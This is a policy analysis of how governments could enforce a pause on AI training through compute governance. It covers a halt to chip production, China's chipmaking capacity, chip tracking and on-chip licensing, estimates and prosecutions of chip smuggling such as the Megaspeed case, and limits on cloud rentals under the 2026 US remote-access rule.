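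The ten-year figure is the weakest part of the plan. If better methods halved the compute needed every year, which is slower than any estimate Barnett cites, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 after ten years. If they cut it to a third every year, the model would take about two. The op-ed acknowledges that the duration depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient, and that cheating could become easier to hide. Scher and colleagues also think their own draft would suffice technically if governments adopted it today but would weaken as methods advanced.

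Aging hardware helps the plan. Krueger says the group's analysis suggests that governments could locate more than 99.9 percent of existing chips. If that is right, about 20,000 would remain hidden. Someone who owned all of them and wanted to train a model with ten times Astra's compute in the same time would need methods fifty times as efficient. That would take about three and a half years if efficiency tripled each year, and more than five and a half if it only doubled. By then many of the chips would be near the end of their lives. On these numbers, the plan could hold for several years. To hold for ten, it would also need limits on research, or much slower progress in methods than the field has seen.

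The economic costs depend on how quickly governments retire the old chips. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 for an H100, 20.2 million similar chips would have cost over $600 billion, and two-thirds of them would be nearly new when the halt began. Waiting for them to wear out would spare their owners most of the loss, but inspectors would have to guard training-capable chips for half the pause. The proposal is to retire the chips as inference-only production increases, but how long that would take is unknown.

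Investors have already sold chip stocks in response to much milder ideas. On the Monday after Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Nvidia fell 3 percent, AMD 4 percent and Intel 6 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). One analyst quoted there expected no material slowdown in the AI business because existing models could keep serving customers. But he was talking about a pause in developing models, and chip makers would suffer more if governments banned their main product.

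A pause could also make a few companies very rich, because nobody could train a competitor to the approved models. The op-ed acknowledges that the developers could become "privileged monopolists" without regulation. It proposes internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared work. That would protect projects like AlphaFold but would not help a startup that wanted to compete with OpenAI.

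### Could China keep making its own?

The analysis so far assumes that chipmakers would comply with a halt. The companies that run the key steps in chipmaking are in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and the United States, so if China refused to join, the halt's effectiveness would depend on how many chips China could make without those companies.

Huawei's chips are respectable. Its Ascend 910C performs about 780 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, nearly four-fifths as many as an H100. The H20, a chip Nvidia weakened to comply with US rules, performs 148 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Senators lobby for SAFE Chips Act*. But Huawei can't make many chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, equivalent to about 160,000 H100s if all were 910Cs.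 The world's stock would grow by about 40 million chips in the next year if it kept tripling. For a slowdown, though, a more useful comparison is the number of chips in a single large run. A year of Huawei's production at that ceiling would fill a cluster with more chips than Fithian's minimum for Astra. China would fall far behind in total compute but could still train very large models.

Training requires thousands of chips to work together for months without failing, so fast chips alone are not enough. According to press reports in August 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried and failed to train a model on Huawei chips. Alibaba claims to train models on chips it designed itself. If that is right, the software problem is becoming more manageable, but Alibaba still needs a factory to make the chips.

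The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes advanced chips without EUV machines. It uses older deep ultraviolet machines, which print with longer-wavelength light, and makes several passes to print a single layer. Each pass adds cost and risk of error, so fewer of the chips work. A slowdown that controlled only EUV machines would therefore leave China with an expensive way to make AI chips. Memory is another obstacle, because the US has restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024 and Chinese firms are still trying to produce their own in volume.

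China is also trying to build EUV machines. Press reports in December 2025 described a prototype in Shenzhen that could generate EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The official goal was to make them by 2028. Fithian judged in late 2026 that China could build the second-best type of lithography machine, but still needed other components from abroad and had not come close to having the whole supply chain at home. Even if the 2028 goal slipped by a few years, China would still have an EUV machine before a ten-year pause ended.

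A secret factory is much less likely. Koopmanschap and Barten consider covert production of frontier chips infeasible today because the plants are too large and complex. That could change as better training methods make simpler chips good enough, though they expect hidden data centers to become a problem first. Barnett adds that new ways of making semiconductors have taken decades to mature. None of them models a covert factory in detail, but the conclusion is convincing because a factory needs so many specialized machines, suppliers and engineers. A government that keeps making chips openly is a more realistic worry. Fithian thinks other countries could slow it down a lot, but that getting a superpower to agree to a pause would be much easier than imposing one.

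### What the allies would have to give up

Washington can't close this route alone, because the most important machines come from other countries. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would press allied governments to match American restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China. The bill isn't about slowing AI in the United States, but it would tighten the same chokepoints that a production halt would rely on. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis backed it in November 2026 on *Jensen Out, MATCH Act In?*, a ChinaTalk podcast episode recorded just after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Patel considers the bill far more important to American interests than a rival proposal to restrict remote chip rental. He also called Huang and Nvidia the biggest opponents of cutting off chip sales to China, so Huang's departure may make such restrictions easier to pass.

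Denying machines to China is still a much smaller request than a halt. Under the MATCH Act, ASML would lose Chinese customers, but TSMC and the South Korean memory makers could keep selling to Nvidia and Google. A halt would end those sales. A hardwired pause would let TSMC keep some of the business by making the inference-only chips. But if factories built those chips the way Taalas does, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would lose nearly all of their AI memory sales. South Korea would then have more reason than Taiwan to resist, or to insist on designs that still use its memory.

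Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that when countries act unilaterally, circumvention tends to happen in the gaps between their rules. Chip production has few such gaps, because a firm that TSMC turns away has almost no other manufacturer to use. This scarcity of suppliers also gives Taiwan and the Netherlands close to a veto over production, and in a slowdown Washington would be asking them to restrict American buyers too.

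## Can chips be kept track of once they are sold?

Halting chip production would leave about 20 million AI chips in service, so officials would also need to know where those chips are and who holds them. Nobody keeps a record of this today. Without one, several hundred thousand chips banned under US export controls have probably reached China, most of them through middlemen.

### How many chips there are, and who owns them

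The public counts come from Epoch AI, which infers them from financial reports and analysts' estimates. In January 2026 the world's total passed 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Koopmanschap and Barten use a later count of 20.2 million. Epoch AI can name the owners of 15.7 million of these, but not of the other 4.5 million, or 22 percent.

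The 20.2 million figure is probably also in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at roughly a quarter of the world total. A newer chip such as Nvidia's B200 counts for more than two H100s, so the number of physical chips to track may be smaller.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, so officials could account for most of it by dealing with these firms, all of which publish financial reports. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the other owners. Many may be ordinary businesses, but a regime would have to identify them before it could request information from them.

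Identifying a chip's owner is also much easier than locating the chip. Epoch AI's estimates don't match serial numbers to buildings, and an owner may be renting the chips to someone else.

### What tracking would involve

A chip registry would start at the packaging plant, which would give every chip a serial number and, ideally, a secret key built into the silicon. The maker would enter the number in a database. Each buyer would then report the chip's arrival, the data center that holds it, and any later sale or scrapping. Inspectors would visit data centers and compare the chips in a sample of racks with the database.

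Reports show who last claimed to have a chip. A front company can keep filing them after it has shipped the chips elsewhere, so they are worth little without inspections, and an inspection only confirms where the chips are that day. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling to China, describes a broker known as William who arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so large that Nvidia staff inspected the site. Epoch AI still counts the 2,400 chips as smuggled.

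Location verification would let officials check more often than they could visit. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, which puts a limit on how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

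A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometers away by fiber, or 1,500 if the signal could travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem closer because the answer can't arrive any sooner.

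Anyone who extracted the chip's key could have another device answer from the approved place, so the chip needs tamper-resistant hardware to hold the key. An owner could also leave the chip offline. Officials would have to treat a long silence as a reason to visit, even though some chips would be offline for innocent reasons, such as repairs or use on a secure network with no internet connection.

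On-chip licensing would stop a chip from working once its permission ran out. The chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, would check for a license signed by an authority and valid for a limited period or amount of use, such as a few weeks or a set number of operations. The chip would need a trustworthy clock or counter and a way to stop its owner from installing older firmware without the check. A smuggled chip would run only until its last license expired. People could still defeat the check by exploiting a firmware flaw or altering the hardware, and anyone who stole the authority's signing key could issue licenses for every chip.

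Remote disabling switches off a particular chip by sending it a command. It fails if the chip is disconnected, which is easy to do. An expiring license is harder to evade because a disconnected chip can't renew its license and stops working when it expires.

| Measure | What it establishes | What the chip must contain | Main weakness | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Who last claimed to hold the chip | A serial number, preferably tied to a secret key | False reports from front companies | No official global registry |
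| Location verification | That the chip is within a certain distance of a server | A protected key and a network connection | Stolen keys; chips kept offline | Nvidia software on some chips |
| On-chip licensing | That an authority has permitted the chip to run | Protected firmware and a clock or counter | Firmware flaws; a stolen signing key | Proposed |
| Remote disabling | Nothing by itself, but it can stop a chip | A way to receive and obey an off command | Chips kept offline; hackers who gain control | Nvidia says its chips have no such switch |

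Nvidia has the closest thing to a working tracking system. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, perhaps one percent of the world's stock, and estimates their location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

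World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is a small program that runs on the customer's own servers and doesn't put a GPS tracker or off switch in the chip. It helps honest customers prove to BIS that their chips are where they should be. A customer planning to divert chips has reason not to install it, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has announced no penalties for failing to comply. Catching those customers would depend on the physical checks Nvidia also plans to make after delivery.

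### How many chips have reached China

Estimates of chip smuggling into China have risen steeply. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, guessed that China would obtain hundreds of controlled chips that year, or plausibly the low thousands. CNAS researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist later put the 2024 total at about 140,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, projected their work forward through 2025, and in April 2026 Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate so far.

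| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways and combined the results. First, it listed the cases in indictments and press investigations, which involve almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, and reached about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each was likely to sell, added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports, and reached about 700,000.

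The agreement between the two calculations is only limited evidence that they are right. The dealer calculation takes many of its ranges from CNAS, so it isn't an independent check on the CNAS figure. The calculation from cases depends on the share of smuggling that investigators discover. Nobody has measured that share for chips, so Epoch AI based its estimate partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and put it at around a quarter, with a range from 10 to 80 percent. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, also make up nearly 90 percent of the alleged total, and no court has ruled that either company diverted chips.

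Even the low estimate would be enough chips for a training run larger than Grok 4's if one developer held them all, but they are scattered among many buyers. Epoch AI's central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's computing power. It excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Chip smuggling survives because demand is high and the risks inside China are low. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for tighter controls, cites an estimate that Chinese companies wanted 1.8 million of Nvidia's H20 chips a year, nine times Huawei's annual output. Epoch AI found that smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times their original price, and notes that selling them is legal in China. American investigators therefore have to catch the chips before they reach China.

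### The prosecutions

The largest case involves employees of the American server maker Supermicro. US prosecutors accuse them of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers, containing about 80,000 chips by Epoch AI's estimate, to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment states that $510 million worth reached China in April and May of 2025, and suggests that at least half of the total did.

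According to the indictment, the front company ordered far more servers than it could store or use. Officials running a chip registry could look for such mismatches by comparing a buyer's orders with the electricity and floor space available to it. Eighty thousand chips, for example, would need more than 100 megawatts even if each drew only as much power as an H100. BIS eventually put a hold on shipments to the front company, long before the charges became public.

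The other cases are much smaller. A plea deal involving the company Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s that investigators believe reached China. Epoch AI's list also includes about 1,600 H100s in the ALX Solutions case and 400 older A100s in the Janford Realtor case. More recently, police arrested a California man accused of smuggling over $300 million worth of chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

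In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments counted 17 defendants across six investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Commerce also claimed that its fines for export violations had risen 18-fold since the Biden administration. These figures show that the government is catching more people, but not whether fewer chips are getting through.

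### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business, became Southeast Asia's largest buyer of Nvidia chips within three years. The US government has investigated it for more than two years without bringing charges.

Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. Greenwood and Cameron (2026) report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that Singapore opened a separate investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents then visited the company with Singapore police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department later took over the Commerce investigation.

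The main public evidence that Megaspeed may have diverted chips comes from Bloomberg, which reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but that Nvidia had cataloged the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing chips could be in China, in storage, or somewhere Nvidia didn't look, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none. The New York Times later reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months after the "no sell" decision. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given permission for them.

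The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when news broke of an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, who is not related to him. US officials suspect her of spying for China. No court has tested that claim, and Beijing calls it groundless. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) recounts a New York Times report that Commerce's investigation moved to the Justice Department after a senior Nvidia executive contacted Commerce officials. Democratic lawmakers are now examining whether Nvidia influenced the investigation.

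On November 23 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, so suppliers need a license to send them American goods, which BIS will normally refuse. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS based the decision on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not find that diversion had occurred. The Chinese technology company Alibaba, which owns one of the seven, called the listing "erroneous" and denied diverting chips, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Malaysia promised to tell its data centers not to host or serve any of the seven companies.

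Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* reports that the company has hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its chips. If investigators can verify the inventory, it should help settle the question of the missing 50,000. The criminal investigation continues.

The CAIS Action Fund argues that BIS lacks the resources to stop smuggling. That may be right, but it doesn't explain the delay in blacklisting Megaspeed, which BIS had suspected since 2024. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that Commerce had not listed the company. According to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), Commerce had not added anyone to the list between October 2025 and the Megaspeed listing. Better tracking would have found the missing chips sooner, but someone would still have had to act on the information.

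### What the H200 decision changed

The US government has repeatedly changed which chips China may buy. In April 2025 it began requiring a license for Nvidia's weakened H20 chip. *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) reports that Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion. According to the Financial Times, smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China over the next three months. The US lifted the restriction in July, and demand on the gray market appeared to fall. China then restricted H20 imports itself, and Epoch AI doesn't know whether smuggling picked up again.

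In December 2025 President Trump went further and said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China. The H200 matches the H100's processing speed and has more memory. The Commerce Department issued the rules a month later. The deal excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, Newsday reported. Democratic senators objected that the H200 could aid China's military and cyberattacks.

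If the H20 episode is a guide, legal H200 sales should make smuggling chips of that class less profitable. They would do little to reduce smuggling of Blackwell chips, which were already the most sought after on the gray market in mid-2025. But legal sales have hardly begun, so smugglers still have a market. In August 2026 Nvidia described its revenue from Chinese data centers as near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

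The policy also makes violations harder to prove. When China could not lawfully buy H200s, finding one there was strong evidence of smuggling. Now investigators have to match a chip's serial number to a sale to show that it arrived without a license, so a partial ban needs a better registry than a complete ban does.

### The Chip Security Act and its critics

Congress could soon require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI chips and notify the government if they suspect that any have reached prohibited users. Lawmakers introduced the bill, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025. The draft allows tracking through inspections, statements from the companies, or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Company statements would add little to what Nvidia already collects, so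 the bill's value depends largely on which method the government accepts.

The bill is not yet law. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defense authorization bill, along with the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more control over chip exports. The White House had not endorsed any of the three by mid-November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace there was as much as a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

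The chip industry's main objection is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account. The rollout of Fleet Intelligence suggests that the basic technology works, but it doesn't show that tracking would work on a chip whose owner was trying to hide it. A September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that using signals from the chips would be the cheapest of the three methods.

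Nvidia has also argued that tracking would solve a minor problem. In October it called the diversion found so far "insignificant" and tiny compared with the capacity China already has. Epoch AI estimates that diverted chips make up a third of China's total capacity, which suggests the problem is larger, although Nvidia was referring only to known cases.

Nvidia's objection to disabling chips is stronger. Some policymakers had suggested kill switches for exported chips. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports that Nvidia replied in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them. A single mechanism that could shut down a large share of the world's AI chips would be an attractive target for criminals and hostile governments. Designers could reduce the danger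 by requiring several parties to approve a shutdown and by publishing the mechanism for outsiders to test.

Beijing worries that Washington would control the mechanism. Days before Nvidia's statement, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20. The concern is reasonable, and a location check meant to catch smuggling to China offers China nothing in return. Beijing might find the same technology more acceptable in a treaty if Chinese experts could examine it, Chinese chips carried it too, and neither government could switch off the other's chips on its own.

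The Chip Security Act would not disable anything, but Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a license before connecting. It would resemble the on-chip licensing that the Compute Pause Button depends on, although Foster's purpose is export control.

### What a stricter global regime would face

Smuggling is a bigger threat to a low compute ceiling than to a high one. The 1,776 H100s in the Hao Global case could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest of the proposed ceilings, in about nineteen days. A single broker whom Epoch AI calls Mike handled 4,800 chips, more than enough for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in ninety days. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time would take about 370,000 chips, more than half of Epoch AI's central estimate for all those smuggled to China through 2025. One large deal could therefore supply enough chips to break either of the two lowest ceilings,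 while breaking the highest would take a larger smuggling operation than any known case.

Cost would not stop a well-funded startup either. At $31,000 each, the 370 H100s needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in ninety days would cost about $11 million, or about $23 million at double the price.

Chip smuggling already exceeds what some plans assume. By the end of 2025, chips smuggled to China made up about 3 percent of the world's stock on Epoch AI's central estimate, while Plan A expects to leave 1 to 1.5 percent of compute untracked. Supporters of a hardwired pause hope to locate more than 99.9 percent. Under a treaty, China would police its own dealers, but the potential buyers would include American companies with far more money than today's gray-market customers.

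Enforcement would also need to be much faster. More than two years passed between Commerce's first suspicions about Megaspeed and the company's blacklisting, enough time for eight ninety-day training runs. Automatic consequences would help. For example, chipmakers could be required to stop deliveries and repairs for any buyer whose chips went missing, without waiting for prosecutors to prove where the chips had gone.

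New chips could carry the necessary hardware from the factory, but chips already sold would be harder to track. Governments could offer their owners an amnesty for registering them, and refuse repairs and software updates to owners who didn't. Inspectors could then check manufacturers' records for serial numbers that had not been registered. They would know how many chips were missing, but not where they were.

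## Can cloud providers enforce limits on their customers?

A company that rents AI chips cannot smuggle them because they stay in the cloud provider's data center. The provider knows where the chips are, bills for every hour of use and can cut the customer off. Many AI developers rent chips because a data center for tens of thousands of them costs so much to build. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed using cloud providers as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Governments already have a similar arrangement with airlines, which verify passengers' identities, keep records of them and refuse boarding after certain violations.

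### What a provider can do and see

Heim and colleagues give providers four roles.

- Securing means protecting model weights, data and methods from thieves. Somebody who steals a finished model does not have to train one.
- Record keeping means noting which customers used how much computing power.
- Verifying means checking who the customers are and whether their reports are true, for example that a training run stayed below a threshold.
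- Enforcing means refusing or withdrawing service, for example from a developer without a required license.

Reporting to the government is a separate duty in this scheme. Without it, a regulator would learn little from the providers' records.

Cloud providers already have much of the information they would need to enforce limits. They know who pays and for how many chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip rented for one hour). Because they own the network equipment and the power supply, they can measure how much data the chips exchange and how much electricity they draw without opening the customer's files. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably use these data to recognize a large training run and estimate its compute, but say that detecting customers who disguise their work is an unsolved problem.

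The number of chip-hours a customer rents sets a firm upper limit on the computation it can do with them. An H100 running at its peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest ceiling in the draft treaties, therefore takes at least 280,000 H100-hours, and about 800,000 at 35 percent utilization. A provider could question only the customers above 280,000 H100-hours, provided that those below it weren't also renting elsewhere.

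Providers can't tell from billing and power data what a model was trained on or whether the developer ran a required safety test. Checking either would require access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing, which keeps a customer's work hidden even from the provider, could eventually let customers prove these facts without revealing anything else.

### How renting became an evasion route

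The first US rules on cloud customers dealt only with collecting information. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for know-your-customer checks, in which a provider finds out who its customers are and who owns them. According to *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024), the aim was to find out whether foreigners were training AI models in American data centers. The order also required developers to report plans for training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the customer checks to Americans using compute at frontier levels, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

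BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips sent to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. Most companies took this to mean chips that a Chinese company would own or receive, so at first, renting chips out to Chinese customers seemed to be allowed.

Chinese developers were barred from buying the best Nvidia chips and could not get enough from Huawei, so they had good reason to rent. Southeast Asia had data centers nearby, and Malaysia in particular welcomed them. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train AI for finance and science. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained their latest language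 models on rented chips in the region. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200s.

None of this was secret, and Tan described it in May 2026 as perfectly legal. Chinese companies could also have rented chips in the United States, but Tan thinks they mostly avoided this because the US government can collect intelligence more easily there.

The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access supplies 24 percent of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips supply 22 percent, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report. An analyst at Hutong Research, quoted in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, puts the overseas share at about 30 percent. Stopping smuggling alone would have left China with remote access, a legal route of about the same size.

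### The remote-access rule, step by step

BIS has little direct power over foreign cloud companies, but it can control the supply of American chips. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, uses that power to restrict chip rentals.

Its main provision, section 744.24, applies to anyone who exports advanced chips or passes them on abroad. They need a license if they know the chips are going to a data center that gives, or will give, companies from China and the other listed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. A foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026), so a seller can't escape the rule by avoiding proof.

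The 12 million TPP can be in one data center or spread across several linked ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centers as sites that share resources and workloads over a network as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't stay below the limit by dividing one pool of chips among several linked sites.

The seller must also obtain records of the data center's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt first. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers customers from other countries who train models for Chinese companies or supply models to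 them.

The rule also applies after the chips are sold. A data center operator that later starts renting too much compute to Chinese companies needs its own license, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Operators that were doing so before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or stop. Those that do neither could lose access to future chips, be fined, face criminal charges or be blacklisted.

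Separately, shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license whatever their use, because BIS sees a higher risk that buyers there will divert them. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS each month. According to National Law Review (2026), the reports must identify the buyers and their parent companies, the product, its TPP and the quantity. BIS would have a continuing record of these sales, part of what a chip registry would need.

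The exemption for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts for users, could be hard to police. Data centers may supply these systems with any amount of compute, provided the operator shows that they do nothing else. Alibaba and ByteDance both run recommenders and build advanced AI models, so a provider would need to know what their software does, which it can't learn from billing records.

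### What 12 million TPP amounts to

Dividing 12 million TPP by 16, for 16-bit numbers, gives 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, whatever the chips. National Law Review puts an H100 at 15,832 TPP, so it takes 758 H100s to exceed the limit. It takes only 334 of the newer B200s, at about 36,000 each. At 35 percent utilization over ninety days:

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

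The same calculation shows how far the known rentals exceeded the limit.

| Rental | Chips | Aggregate TPP | FLOP in ninety days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit without a license | About 750 H100s | 12 million | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| INF Tech in Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwells (counted as B200s) | 83 million | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Tencent from a Japanese provider | 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 9 × 10²⁵ |

Tan notes that INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. That is right by recent standards, since a training run the size of Grok 4's would take those chips almost nine years, but they could have matched GPT-4's training compute in about four months. Tencent's much larger order of 15,000 B200s could reach Grok 4's total in about sixteen months.

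A Chinese company that stayed just under the American limit would need about sixty years for a frontier training run, so the rule blocks frontier training at any single provider. It would not stop smaller projects such as DeepSeek-R1, whose estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take about six months. The MIRI draft treaty bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, so its supporters would consider the American limit too loose. The limit is strict compared with past US export rules, since the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice as much computing each year without a license.

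### The first weeks

Companies reacted before BIS had punished anyone. Nvidia paused orders for advanced chips in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report cited in Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026). Bankers paused a proposed $480 million loan for chips that would serve ByteDance in Malaysia. Damac, a Dubai company that supplies infrastructure to Alibaba, cancelled a $49 million land purchase there and lost its deposit. Tencent's president told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China," and Alibaba's chief executive warned that the company might cut its expansion plans.

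This was much faster than the two years BIS took to blacklist Megaspeed. The rule puts pressure on suppliers and lenders, which have a lot to lose, are the easiest companies to deter, and can act without waiting for an investigation. The behavior of operators that serve only Chinese customers will become clearer after the February deadline. Some industry officials expect the smaller ones to disappear from view and smuggle their chips into China.

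For a slowdown, it matters more who uses the chips next. Southeast Asian operators are already looking for American tenants. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that leases chips to ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70 percent of its clients by mid-2027. The rule may slow Chinese developers, but if operators find new tenants, it takes no computing power out of use, and some of that power could go to training American models. A general limit on training would leave operators without these replacement customers. They could still rent chips for inference, but many would lose income and have a stronger motive to cheat.

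### Where provider checks fail

Provider checks are least effective when the provider and the developer are the same company. Google and Meta train models in their own data centers, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google have close commercial ties to the leading AI startups. Heim and colleagues would count a company as its own customer, so that it could not avoid the rules by calling the work internal. The company would have to keep records, but nobody independent would check them. Enforcing a slowdown on these companies would require outside inspectors or licenses for developers. A few American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so this gap covers a large part of frontier training.

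Resellers and shell companies let a customer hide who it is. BIS wrote its ownership test partly to catch Chinese companies that restructure or spin off subsidiaries. According to *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, another Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, Chinese AI companies are already exploring ways to use American and European data centers through local entities without obvious ties to China. Insiders told the Journal that this would be risky and that clusters large enough to train new models would be hard to find. An unknown company asking for 10,000 chips draws more scrutiny than one asking for 300, so know-your-customer checks are much better at preventing frontier training than at keeping a determined customer from getting smaller amounts of compute.

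A customer can also divide its usage among unconnected providers. The American limit applies to each data center or linked group, and no provider can see what its customers rent elsewhere. Five rentals just under the limit would add up to about 3,700 H100s, enough for 10²⁵ FLOP in ninety days. Reaching 10²⁷ would take about 500 rentals, which would be nearly impossible to hide. Training one model across all of them would also require connecting them, and BIS could then treat them as linked. Customers could still run separate jobs, such as small experiments, without connecting the rentals.

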